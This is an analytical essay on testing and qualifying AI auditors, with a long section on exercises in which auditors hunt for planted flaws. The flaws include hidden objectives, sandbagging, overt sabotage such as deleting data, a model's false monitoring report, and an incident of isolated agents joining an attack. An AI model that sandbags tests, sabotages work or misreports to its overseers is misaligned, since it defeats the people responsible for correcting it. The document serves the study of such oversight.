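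The formula works for false alarms too. An auditor who examines 14 sound systems without reporting a flaw has shown a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, with 95% confidence. A test with 14 flawed and 14 sound systems would screen out both auditors who miss flaws and auditors who report them everywhere. But an auditor who finds 95% of flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of sound systems would get all 28 right, and so pass, only about 24% of the time.

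Organisers should not tell candidates how many systems are flawed. If candidates knew that exactly half were, they could rank the 28 systems from most to least suspicious and report the top 14. Auditors don't have this information about real clients. The American Petroleum Institute keeps the number secret in its test, and some of the specimens may have no flaws at all.

Candidates should also have to say what is wrong and where. The Petroleum Institute requires candidates to identify the type and position of most of the flaws they find. Without a similar requirement, an AI auditor who suspected a model for a bad reason would get the same credit as one who found the actual problem.

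### Paying for tests and keeping them secret

Realistic test cases are expensive. For the vessel tests, the nuclear industry made eight steel plates that together weigh more than 25 tonnes and contain over 200 flaws. Supplies for the Houston lab's blind toxicology cases cost $28,901 in 2018, compared with $1,765 for the announced tests the lab bought from outside. Hundl and colleagues think a blind programme needs at least two full-time staff. Blind tests were cheap in other sections of the lab, because the police supplied old evidence that they were about to destroy.

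A model with a planted flaw is easy to copy, so organisers could give the same one to many candidates. The candidates' time would be a bigger constraint. METR usually needs at least a week for a new model, and at one week each, a team would need more than half a year to get through 14 flawed and 14 sound systems.

The organisers could shorten the test by putting several flaws in one system and marking each part separately, as the Petroleum Institute does with sections of a weld. The results would be less independent, though, because finding one flaw might lead an auditor to the next. They could also set shorter tasks, such as examining a set of transcripts or one company record. This would allow more cases but would not test whether the auditor can plan a whole audit.

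The nuclear industry also splits the test in two. A procedure must first detect every flaw in a set of 30 or more, and each inspector then takes a smaller test using that procedure. An AI audit firm could similarly test its method once on a large set of cases and each of its auditors on a smaller set. If the firm changed its software, it might only have to repeat part of the test, as nuclear inspection firms do. Splitting the test would save less money if AI audit methods changed every few months.

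Test cases must be kept secret because one leak can spoil many of them. An auditor who finds 70% of flaws has a 0.7% chance of passing the 14-flaw test, but that rises to 8% if the auditor knows seven of the answers beforehand. The EPRI review kept the exact sizes of the industry's test flaws confidential and extended its published curves beyond the real data so that readers could not work out the sizes. The Petroleum Institute gives specimens false names and does not tell candidates which flaws they missed.

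AI test cases may be harder to protect, because they can end up in a model's training data, as some SWE-bench Verified problems did. A candidate who used a commercial AI model during a test might pass the cases on to its developer. The organisers could prevent this by making candidates work on the organisers' computers, but candidates would then lack some of their usual tools.

Coaching for the test is useful if auditors practise on flaws that resemble those in real audits. Teaching them that the organisers always hide flaws in the same part of a system helps only with the test. Organisers can reduce this kind of coaching by varying the cases and publishing a separate practice set with answers. The answers matter because people improve faster when they learn what they missed. Inspectors rarely learn this on the job, and auditors who miss a flaw in a real company may never find out.

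### Qualifying people or teams

A team can be competent even if some members could not pass the test alone. ISO/IEC 42006 already lets members of an audit team pool much of the required knowledge, and a frontier audit may need both a cyber specialist and someone who can interview staff. Testing each person on the whole job would exclude useful specialists, but testing only the team would not show which members found the flaws.

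Two examiners agreed on every firearms result in Houston, so Neuman and colleagues could not say how well either would have done alone. A clean team record might come from one excellent examiner correcting a poor one.

Two auditors can also find more flaws than one. If each finds 70% of flaws and their misses are independent, together they find 91%, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The gain is much smaller if both miss the same hard flaws, as people with the same training may well do. Two auditors who each raise false alarms on 10% of sound systems would also together raise them on up to 20%, unless they check each other's findings.

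A reasonable arrangement would qualify the team for the whole audit and test individuals on their own specialities. The team's qualification should lapse when someone essential leaves. Otherwise a firm could stay qualified after a developer hired away the only person who knew how to test for dangerous cyber abilities.

### How long a pass should last

Nuclear inspectors qualified to look for one kind of crack had to retake the test every three years, and on average only 57% passed. Many may have lost their skill, but the pass rate alone doesn't show how quickly skill fades, because a short test also fails some good inspectors by bad luck and passes some poor ones by good luck. Allowing resits makes lucky passes more common. An inspector who finds only half of all flaws has a 19% chance of passing a test that requires finding at least four out of five, but a 46% chance of passing at least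 once in three attempts.

The Air Force trial gives better evidence that recent practice matters. In three comparisons, inspectors who did the work most of the week found 76%, 50% and 81% of cracks, while those who did it only occasionally found 60%, 30% and 59% in the same specimens. The trial found no clear link between the share of cracks inspectors found and the length of their training or experience. These were only six inspections, but they suggest that an auditor's qualification should depend partly on continuing to do the work.

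Medical boards have moved towards more frequent checks. ABIM, the internal medicine board, reports a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took its continuing assessment, which gives them quarterly progress reports. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors joined the assessment, so the study supports the idea that the questions measure something useful, but not that answering them improved the doctors' care.

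A model tester's pass would also have to expire when the test tasks no longer resembled current systems. METR's tasks gave unreliable results for the strongest models after 14 months, which suggests retesting at least once a year. An auditor who qualified on chatbots should take a new test before auditing agents, even if they passed the last one only six months ago. Governance auditors could probably go longer between full tests, since the signs of a skipped review change little.

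Small tests every few months would suit model testers better than one large test every three years. Five flawed and five sound cases each quarter would add up to 20 of each in a year, and the organisers could replace a few old cases each time. A regulator could judge each auditor on the running total, so that one unlucky quarter would not disqualify them.

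## What happens when auditors are tested on AI models with planted flaws?

Since March 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AISI have asked people, and later AI agents, to audit models with planted flaws. The researchers wanted to learn which auditing methods work, not to license auditors, so most of the exercises are too small to qualify an auditor. But the exercises give the most direct evidence so far of how often auditors find a serious flaw that the testers know is in a language model.

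### A hidden aim

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first of these exercises, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of four teams found the hidden aim of the model they examined. The model tried to exploit about 50 biases that the researchers had invented for its reward model, a second model that scores a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a later copy, which recommended films for no reason and wrote whole numbers with decimal points. To win, the teams had to work out the aim behind such oddities, not just notice them.

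The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about its skill, since it might have succeeded with the same access as the others.

Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent, which found the aim in 13% of attempts, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The agent tended to fix on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were those for reading the model's internals and searching its training data, which is consistent with the result from human auditors. Anthropic developed the agent on the same model it used for the test, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

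One of two other agents writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to pick out the real problems.

### Deliberate underperformance

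AISI set its auditors the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests. A developer could wrongly conclude that such a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other team had to say which ones did. The other three models did not sandbag, but the first team gave two of them harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

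In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours and the models' weights, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three sound models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the sandbagger they had missed.

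In one false alarm, the auditors' expectations misled them. They were testing a copy of a small, sound model that had been altered to look larger, and they already had the original for comparison. Because they expected a larger model to do better, they found its repeated mistakes suspicious and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. They had probably overstated their confidence because the rules rewarded high figures.

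In the second phase the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test can bring out an ability it has been hiding. The scores of the sandbagger they had missed in the first phase jumped, and the auditors identified it. They also cleared one of the sound models. But they lost confidence in their earlier finding about the other sandbagger, so they classified two of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, while their false alarms fell from three to two.

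The same technique would have raised the second sandbagger's score on a set of hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to set it up. It also raised the score of one model that was not sandbagging by 10 points on hard science questions, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. An auditor could check that a developer had done this, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is sandbagging.

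The auditors had done much better in a practice round. In 40 person-hours they caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms on three sound models. The team that prepared those models had made only a token effort to make them difficult. The same auditors judged four in five models correctly in the practice round and one in five in the other, so a regulator who saw only one round could have badly misjudged them.

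### Open sabotage

In January 2026, an auditor correctly identified which of five AI models sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Three of them did. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which was a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. An AI agent first ran about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results.

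This was a much easier test than AISI's, because the saboteurs didn't try to hide what they did. Even so, the agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote an overall summary. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

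### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of planted flaws. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of a model, using different training methods, to make 56 models. These models rarely admit to their behaviour.

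The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the best extra tool. That tool makes the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and uses a second AI model to write varied texts to try.

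Some behaviours were far easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely identified the flaw in a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. With a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on two of the four versions of this model.

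Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor reports a flaw in a model that has none. The auditing agent also isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, whereas a company that received ten reported flaws from an auditor would want to know which one was real.

Lie-detection methods can look much less effective when false alarms are limited. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests several methods on eight models with hidden goals. One method uses a separate AI model to interpret the tested model's activations. Given one lie and one honest answer, it would rate the lie as more suspicious about 94% of the time. But when false alarms were limited to no more than 2% of honest answers, it caught only 43% of the lies. Relying on the tested model's own report caught 39%, so access to the internals added little. These figures are medians across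 the eight models, and they measure the methods alone, without an auditor interpreting the results.

### Too few flaws to qualify anyone

An auditor must find 14 out of 14 flaws to show a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, and 29 out of 29 to show at least 90%. The table compares the exercises with these numbers.

| Exercise | Auditor | Distinct planted flaws | Sound models | Flaws found | False alarms |
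|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, March 2025 | Four human teams | 1 | None | Three teams found it | Not measured |
| Same model, July 2025 | AI agent | 1 | None | 13% of attempts; 42% when pooled | Not measured |
| Broad search, July 2025 | AI agent, with human review | 10 | None reported | 7 | Not reported |
| Sandbagging, practice round | One human team | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sandbagging, first phase | The same team | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
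| Sandbagging, second phase | The same team | The same 2 | The same 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Open sabotage, January 2026 | One researcher with an AI agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| AuditBench, 2026 | AI agent | 14 | None | 35.5% of runs with chat alone; 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |

No human auditor in these exercises faced more than four planted flaws. By the same arithmetic, finding three saboteurs out of three shows only that the detection rate is at least 37%. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the three models were variations on one flaw, and an auditor who can spot one saboteur will probably spot another. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates at all from one team and ten models.

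AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 distinct flaws, because four versions of each model share a behaviour. An agent with a 58% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, would find all 14 about once in 2,000 attempts. A qualifying test could not use these models, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published them with descriptions of every behaviour, but the models would make a good practice set.

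### Skill, tools or access?

The exercises measure the effects of tools and access much better than they measure auditors' skill. To measure skill, the organisers would have to give several auditors the same models, tools, access and time. The hidden-aim exercise came closest, but all three teams with full access succeeded, so the results cannot show which was the most skilled. AISI's exercise kept the same auditors and changed their access, although they also had more time in the second phase. AuditBench kept the same auditor and changed the tools.

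Tests on models with planted flaws show that an auditor can have a good tool and still fail. In the first phase of AISI's exercise, the auditors looked for deception with probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. The probes clearly flagged the sandbagger that the auditors missed, but the auditors didn't trust them. They had some reason for doubt, since the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models. Someone with more experience of probes might have known which results to believe.

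The AuditBench agent made similar mistakes. It never used the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. In other runs, it read summaries that plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but concluded that the model was flattering the user.

Better software can make up for some of this. The agent's success rate stayed at about 35% with the raw-text tool alone, and rose to 58% only when a second AI model chose the texts. An audit firm with good software could likewise get good results from less skilled staff. A qualifying test that lets auditors use their firm's tools would test the firm fairly, but the result would mean less if one of the auditors moved to a competitor.

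How much an auditor's access matters depends on the flaw. In the hidden-aim exercise, teams that could see inside the model had an advantage. The best AuditBench tools did not need access to model internals, but they did need more control over the model's input than a public chat window allows. On the models hardest to audit, tools that read the internals slightly reduced the agent's success rate.

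Access can also make a test more realistic without changing the result. In a separate experiment, Anthropic used an auditing agent to look for cases in which a model cheats to get a good score. Giving the agent the instructions, tools and code that the model works with in real use raised the tests' win rate for realism from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the model cheated about as often as before.

Auditors in these tests can also benefit from information they would not have in a real audit. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), teams had to say which of two nearly identical networks had learned a harmful behaviour. One method was right every time, but its users had received hints about the behaviour. They also knew that exactly one of the two networks was compromised, whereas an auditor visiting a developer has no second network to compare.

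### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

An auditor who is good at finding planted flaws may not be good at finding natural ones. The usual worry is that planted flaws are too easy to find. Planting a flaw normally involves briefly training a finished model on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that this leaves signs in the model's activations. An AI agent that compared activations before and after such training could identify the subject of the training much more accurately than one that relied on questions. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models that develop bad behaviour gradually.

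Searching the training data may also work unusually well on planted flaws. In the hidden-aim exercise, the training data included documents that described the reward model's biases, so an auditor could find the explanation there. If a model developed a similar aim by accident, its training data would probably not include such documents.

There is also evidence that planted flaws can be harder to find than accidental ones. The organisers of AISI's exercise deliberately chose models and tests that would defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues think a model that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch, because it might discuss its plan in its written reasoning, though it might also be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

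Planting a flaw can damage a model in ways that hinder an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught some of them to answer only "yes" or "no". Unlike a working chatbot, these models gave no reason when an auditor asked them to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained the models to follow the same rules with less damage. They then tried the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's unfinished calculations into words. Its ability to reveal the rule tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

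Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models with harmless planted quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They also planted three biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. How well an AI auditor found these biases again depended on how closely the altered model resembled the original.

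The same flaw can be easy or hard to find depending on how it was planted. Across AuditBench's tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Two techniques had revealed information about the hidden-aim model's aim in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked when Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from a different base model. The organisers of a qualifying test should plant each kind of flaw in several ways, or auditors may learn to recognise the training method instead of the flaw.

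Methods that find planted flaws can find natural ones too. The Anthropic agent that discovered seven of ten planted behaviours also found several in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including one that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This is encouraging, but it does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural flaws the agent missed. Organisers could also test auditors on retired models whose natural flaws have since come to light, provided those flaws had received little publicity.

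Natural flaws also make it hard to guarantee that a model is sound. In the sabotage exercise, one of the two supposedly benign models gave a clearly false and misleading report when assigned to monitor another system. An auditor who called this a serious problem would have been right, even though nobody had planted it. Organisers should therefore have a referee investigate unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms.

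### Safety arguments and company controls

All of these exercises planted the flaw in a model. They therefore provide little evidence about the competence of management-system auditors, who look for flaws in how a company operates, such as a skipped review or a server that too many people can access.

Organisers should be able to create such tests by writing the records of an imaginary company, including a risk assessment dated two weeks after the release it was supposed to approve, and hiring actors to play staff whose accounts conflict. Forensic laboratories already invent police cases, and a set of company files would be cheaper to produce than a model that misbehaves convincingly.

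Auditors are harder to test on safety arguments, in which companies explain why their models are safe enough to release. Organisers could plant a definite mistake, such as a claim that relies on tests of an earlier version of the model. But auditors must also decide whether an argument with no obvious mistakes is strong enough, and experts may disagree about that.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a great deal of disagreement about a related question. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers about which of two proposals was better was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it rose to 68% for judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals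 whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even this result may be partly luck. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used little computation. Both might have done better with more time.

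Checking a safety argument differs from choosing a promising research project because the argument cites evidence an auditor can check, whereas a research proposal is a guess about what will work. Still, if experienced researchers agree on only 77% of the clearest cases, a regulator should not treat one expert's opinion as the correct answer. The regulator could grade auditors on planted mistakes, where the answer is known, and have a panel judge the quality of their reasoning on everything else.

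The exercises also don't test how auditors behave when flaws are rare. Between 40% and 60% of the models in the AISI and sabotage exercises were flawed, and the auditors expected to find something. Suppose an auditor detects 90% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of sound models. If 40% of models are flawed, about 86% of the auditor's alarms are correct. If only 1% are flawed, 1,000 audits produce nine correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 8% are correct. An auditor who did well in an exercise could therefore still raise mostly false alarms in practice. Or they might stop looking carefully after many audits without a finding.

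### AI agents as auditors

The requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 make no sense for an AI agent, which has no degree and cannot have worked in IT for four years. It might easily pass a written examination, but it could do so by recalling answers from its training data. Results on realistic tasks are the only useful evidence of its competence.

Agents are easier to test repeatedly than people, because an agent can start afresh each time, while a human auditor who knows what is wrong with a model can't take the same test again. AuditBench's 16 runs on each of 56 models make 896 runs for every set of tools, far more than any human team could do. With that many runs, researchers can measure whether an agent succeeds consistently or only by luck. Repeated runs don't make up for a shortage of flaws, because results on 14 behaviours don't show whether the agent would find a different one.

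*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes that researchers judge auditing tools by how much they improve agents' scores on a standard set of test models. This would give tool makers a clear target, but it would also encourage them to build tools that suit those particular models. The AuditBench team developed its tools using 12 of the benchmark's 56 models, so the problem already exists on a small scale. A body that qualifies agents would need to test them on flaws that neither the agents' developers nor the tool makers had seen.

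An agent's qualification should cover the whole combination of model, tools and instructions. In AuditBench, the same AI model succeeded in 22.3% of runs with one tool and 58.0% with another, so an agent that passed with one tool might fail with a different one. If the developer updates the underlying model without telling the audit firm, the firm may be using an untested auditor.

A newer model is not necessarily a better auditor. On TASTE, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at other work. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. An audit firm therefore can't assume that the successor to a qualified agent is qualified too. But it can retest the new agent quickly, perhaps overnight, whereas a human auditor might need months.

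For now, the sabotage exercise is a reason to qualify agents together with the people who use them. The agent produced evidence against all three saboteurs, and the researcher recognised what it meant. If the agent had been tested alone, it would have been marked as missing two of them, and the researcher alone could not have held 2,100 conversations in two hours. The pair should also be tested on models that the agent's report wrongly clears, because a person who has seen the agent succeed many times may stop reading the transcripts.

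## Would rotating staff between AI companies and auditors keep skills current?

A test with planted flaws can show that an auditor's skills are out of date, but it does little to update them. Auditors can update their skills by working alongside the company staff who see new models first. The laser builders Collins studied needed contact with someone who had already made a laser work, and some AI testing skills may spread only through such contact. But an auditor who has worked alongside a company's staff may find it harder to judge them.

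### Who moves and what they learn

An audit firm's tester might spend six months on secondment (a temporary posting) to a developer's evaluation team. The tester would practise on unreleased models and pick up know-how that nobody has written down. Back at the firm, they could teach colleagues how to draw out more of a model's capabilities, though a confidentiality agreement would probably bar them from describing the developer's internal systems. They might also have made friends at the company and hope for a permanent job there.

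A developer could instead lend one of its own evaluators to an audit firm or a public institute. One experienced person can train a whole team, so skills might spread faster this way. But the evaluator would learn how the auditors work and could tell the developer which tests to expect. The evaluator might also see a competitor's secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that companies can have this worry whenever they share an auditor.

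A resident inspector works for the regulator but has a desk at the company, usually for years. Residents inspect the company's work rather than take part in it, so they get less practice in its methods than someone on secondment would. But they get to know its systems and staff far better than an auditor who visits once a year.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators began posting inspectors to power plants in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had 20 of them in 1978 and, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, had them at every operating plant by 1981.

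The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed rules for keeping its resident inspectors impartial. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards the company. Managers must watch each inspector at work once a year where practicable, and must record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. Among other things, they look at whether the inspector independently checks what the company says. Resident inspectors must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

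From 1997 the NRC also limited residents to seven years at one plant. Residents live near the plants they inspect, so they had to move house when their time was up. An NRC staff paper (NRC, 1997) already reported that residents had less experience on average than in the past and that more had left in each of the previous four years. In 2025, seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed, although the NRC says this was an improvement. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, blamed the forced moves for some of the difficulty in filling posts.

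In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years. Its staff had concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). But the commission raised the limit because posts were hard to fill, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). It told staff to assess later how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not whether inspectors who stay for ten years find fewer problems. So although the new limit is good evidence of a shortage of inspectors, it is poor evidence that ten years is safe.

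An inspector on site can still miss things. A pipe leaked at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in July 2020. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The NRC’s Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022) found that NRC inspections before the leak had failed to identify pipe insulation that had long been in poor condition, Noozhawk reports. The NRC replied that metal-jacketed insulation hid the corrosion and that nothing showed its inspectors should have found it earlier. Neither account suggests that the inspectors were too friendly with the company.

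The division of work among inspectors at nuclear fuel plants may be the most useful part of the system for AI. In its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC expects residents to be generalists who follow daily operations, while specialists from regional offices inspect subjects such as radiation controls and physical security in depth. Residents must work at least 50 hours a year at night, at weekends or on holidays, without a predictable pattern. A new resident typically overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months.

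A resident at an AI company could likewise attend release meetings and check whether staff follow the safety rules when a deadline is close. Visiting specialists could test the models, using methods they learned at other companies. The resident would not need to be an excellent model tester, which matters because so few people are.

### Examiners inside large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks in March 2018, and some worked inside the banks. *Large Bank Supervision*, a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes the OCC's rotation rules. The examiner in charge of a bank must move to another bank every five years, and the leaders of smaller teams must change positions every ten. But a team leader can meet the second rule by moving from credit risk to asset management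 at the same bank, and then stay for another ten years. A rotation rule for AI auditors should therefore require them to move to a different AI company.

American Banker reports that a review for the OCC recommended moving long-serving resident examiners into shared offices outside the banks, warning that they could get too close to the bank's managers and might miss problems common to several banks. The second concern is about skill, because an auditor who spent five years inside one AI company might know its systems very well but be unaware that a competitor's staff had found a better way to catch models cheating on tests.

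The OCC dropped the plan in 2017. Its new head, Joseph Otting, called the plan impractical and pointed to rotation as a safeguard, according to American Banker. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, had no rotation rule for the case managers who oversee large banks, as American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* explains.

The FDIC tries to stop examiners from going easy on banks they hope to work for by reviewing the working papers of those who leave. But it didn't collect information on where they were going, so it could not easily tell whose papers to review, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020). An AI audit firm could copy the idea cheaply. Whenever an auditor left for a developer, a colleague could repeat part of the auditor's last work on that company. Auditors who knew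 this would have less reason to favor a future employer, and nobody would have to wait before changing jobs.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than borrowing staff by letting aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out many of its safety checks while the manufacturers still pay them. These employees know the aircraft better than government inspectors can, so the FAA gets access to up-to-date expertise.

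Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, in which Boeing employees acted for the agency, created inherent conflicts of interest. It described several cases in which these employees had failed to pass on important safety information. The FAA also did not learn that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

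Boeing's employees had the necessary knowledge, so a better examination for inspectors would not have helped. But an international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to make its own assessment of Boeing's plans for certifying it. An AI auditor that borrowed staff from developers could end up in the same position if the borrowed staff did all the difficult work. Borrowed staff should at least report to the auditor and stay out of audits of their own employer.

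### What studies of the revolving door find

Economists have tested whether the revolving door between regulators and companies leads people to go easy on future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared credit analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not the ratings of other companies they covered.

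The prospect of a private job can also make people work harder. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tracked 336 lawyers at the US financial markets regulator. On average, those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the regulator had pursued their cases more aggressively than their colleagues. One explanation is that law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win. Frontier developers might similarly prefer to hire auditors who have found serious flaws in their models.

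Experience as an auditor can also improve oversight within a company. Naiker and Sharma (2009) found that companies had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls when a former audit partner sat on the board committee that oversees their accounts, even when the partner came from the firm that audited the company. The partners may not have caused the difference, because well-run companies may be better at attracting them.

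The prospect of a future job may be less likely to corrupt auditors when others can easily see good work. A lawyer's victory in court is public, but few people will check whether a patent examiner should have refused an application. AI audits are more like patent examinations, since nobody may know what a careless auditor missed. Regularly testing auditors with planted flaws would make their skill more visible, giving them a better way to impress an employer than leniency.

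### Outsiders inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have already worked inside frontier developers, though for weeks at most in the best-documented cases. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several new vulnerabilities, so Anthropic had something to learn from an outsider. The exercise was a test of Anthropic's systems rather than a training placement, but three weeks of practice on them must have taught the evaluator a good deal too.

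According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's staff spent six unpaid days on site at OpenAI for an investigation published in August. About 1,200 AI agents that should have stayed isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents had joined an attack. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake, so they needed other records to check the transcripts against. Such records are probably easier to get on site than by email, but six days is too short to learn much of a company's unwritten know-how.

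Evaluators can get useful evidence about an AI company without working there. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, for its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This gave METR better evidence for its conclusions but little practice with Anthropic's tools.

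Longer collaborations may do more to keep skills current. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025. The companies gave the institutes deep access to their systems, and they worked together to strengthen safeguards. Staff on both sides could learn from each other without changing employers.

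Public institutes have also hired from developers. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its technical staff of more than 100 includes other people from leading companies. If the institute had refused to hire anyone with recent experience at a developer, it would probably have been much worse at testing models.

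Moves in the other direction have caused more public concern. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of a public research funder. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes a possible loophole in the rules on former officials. The institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to their old job. Rules that cover only permanent jobs would miss such arrangements, so restrictions on AI auditors should also cover secondments.

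### What a cooling-off period costs

A cooling-off period is the time that must pass before someone may audit an organisation they worked for or advised. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. But a long period could exclude too many of the few available experts. In that case, they suggest that recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, while someone else leads it. The auditors would have to justify this exception and disclose it prominently.

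The half-life formula used earlier for credentials also gives the share of perishable knowledge that stays current through a cooling-off period. If the half-life is 12 months, a quarter of that knowledge is still current after two years. The table gives the share for other values.

| Cooling-off period | Half-life 6 months | Half-life 12 months | Half-life 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 84% | 92% |
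| 6 months | 50% | 71% | 84% |
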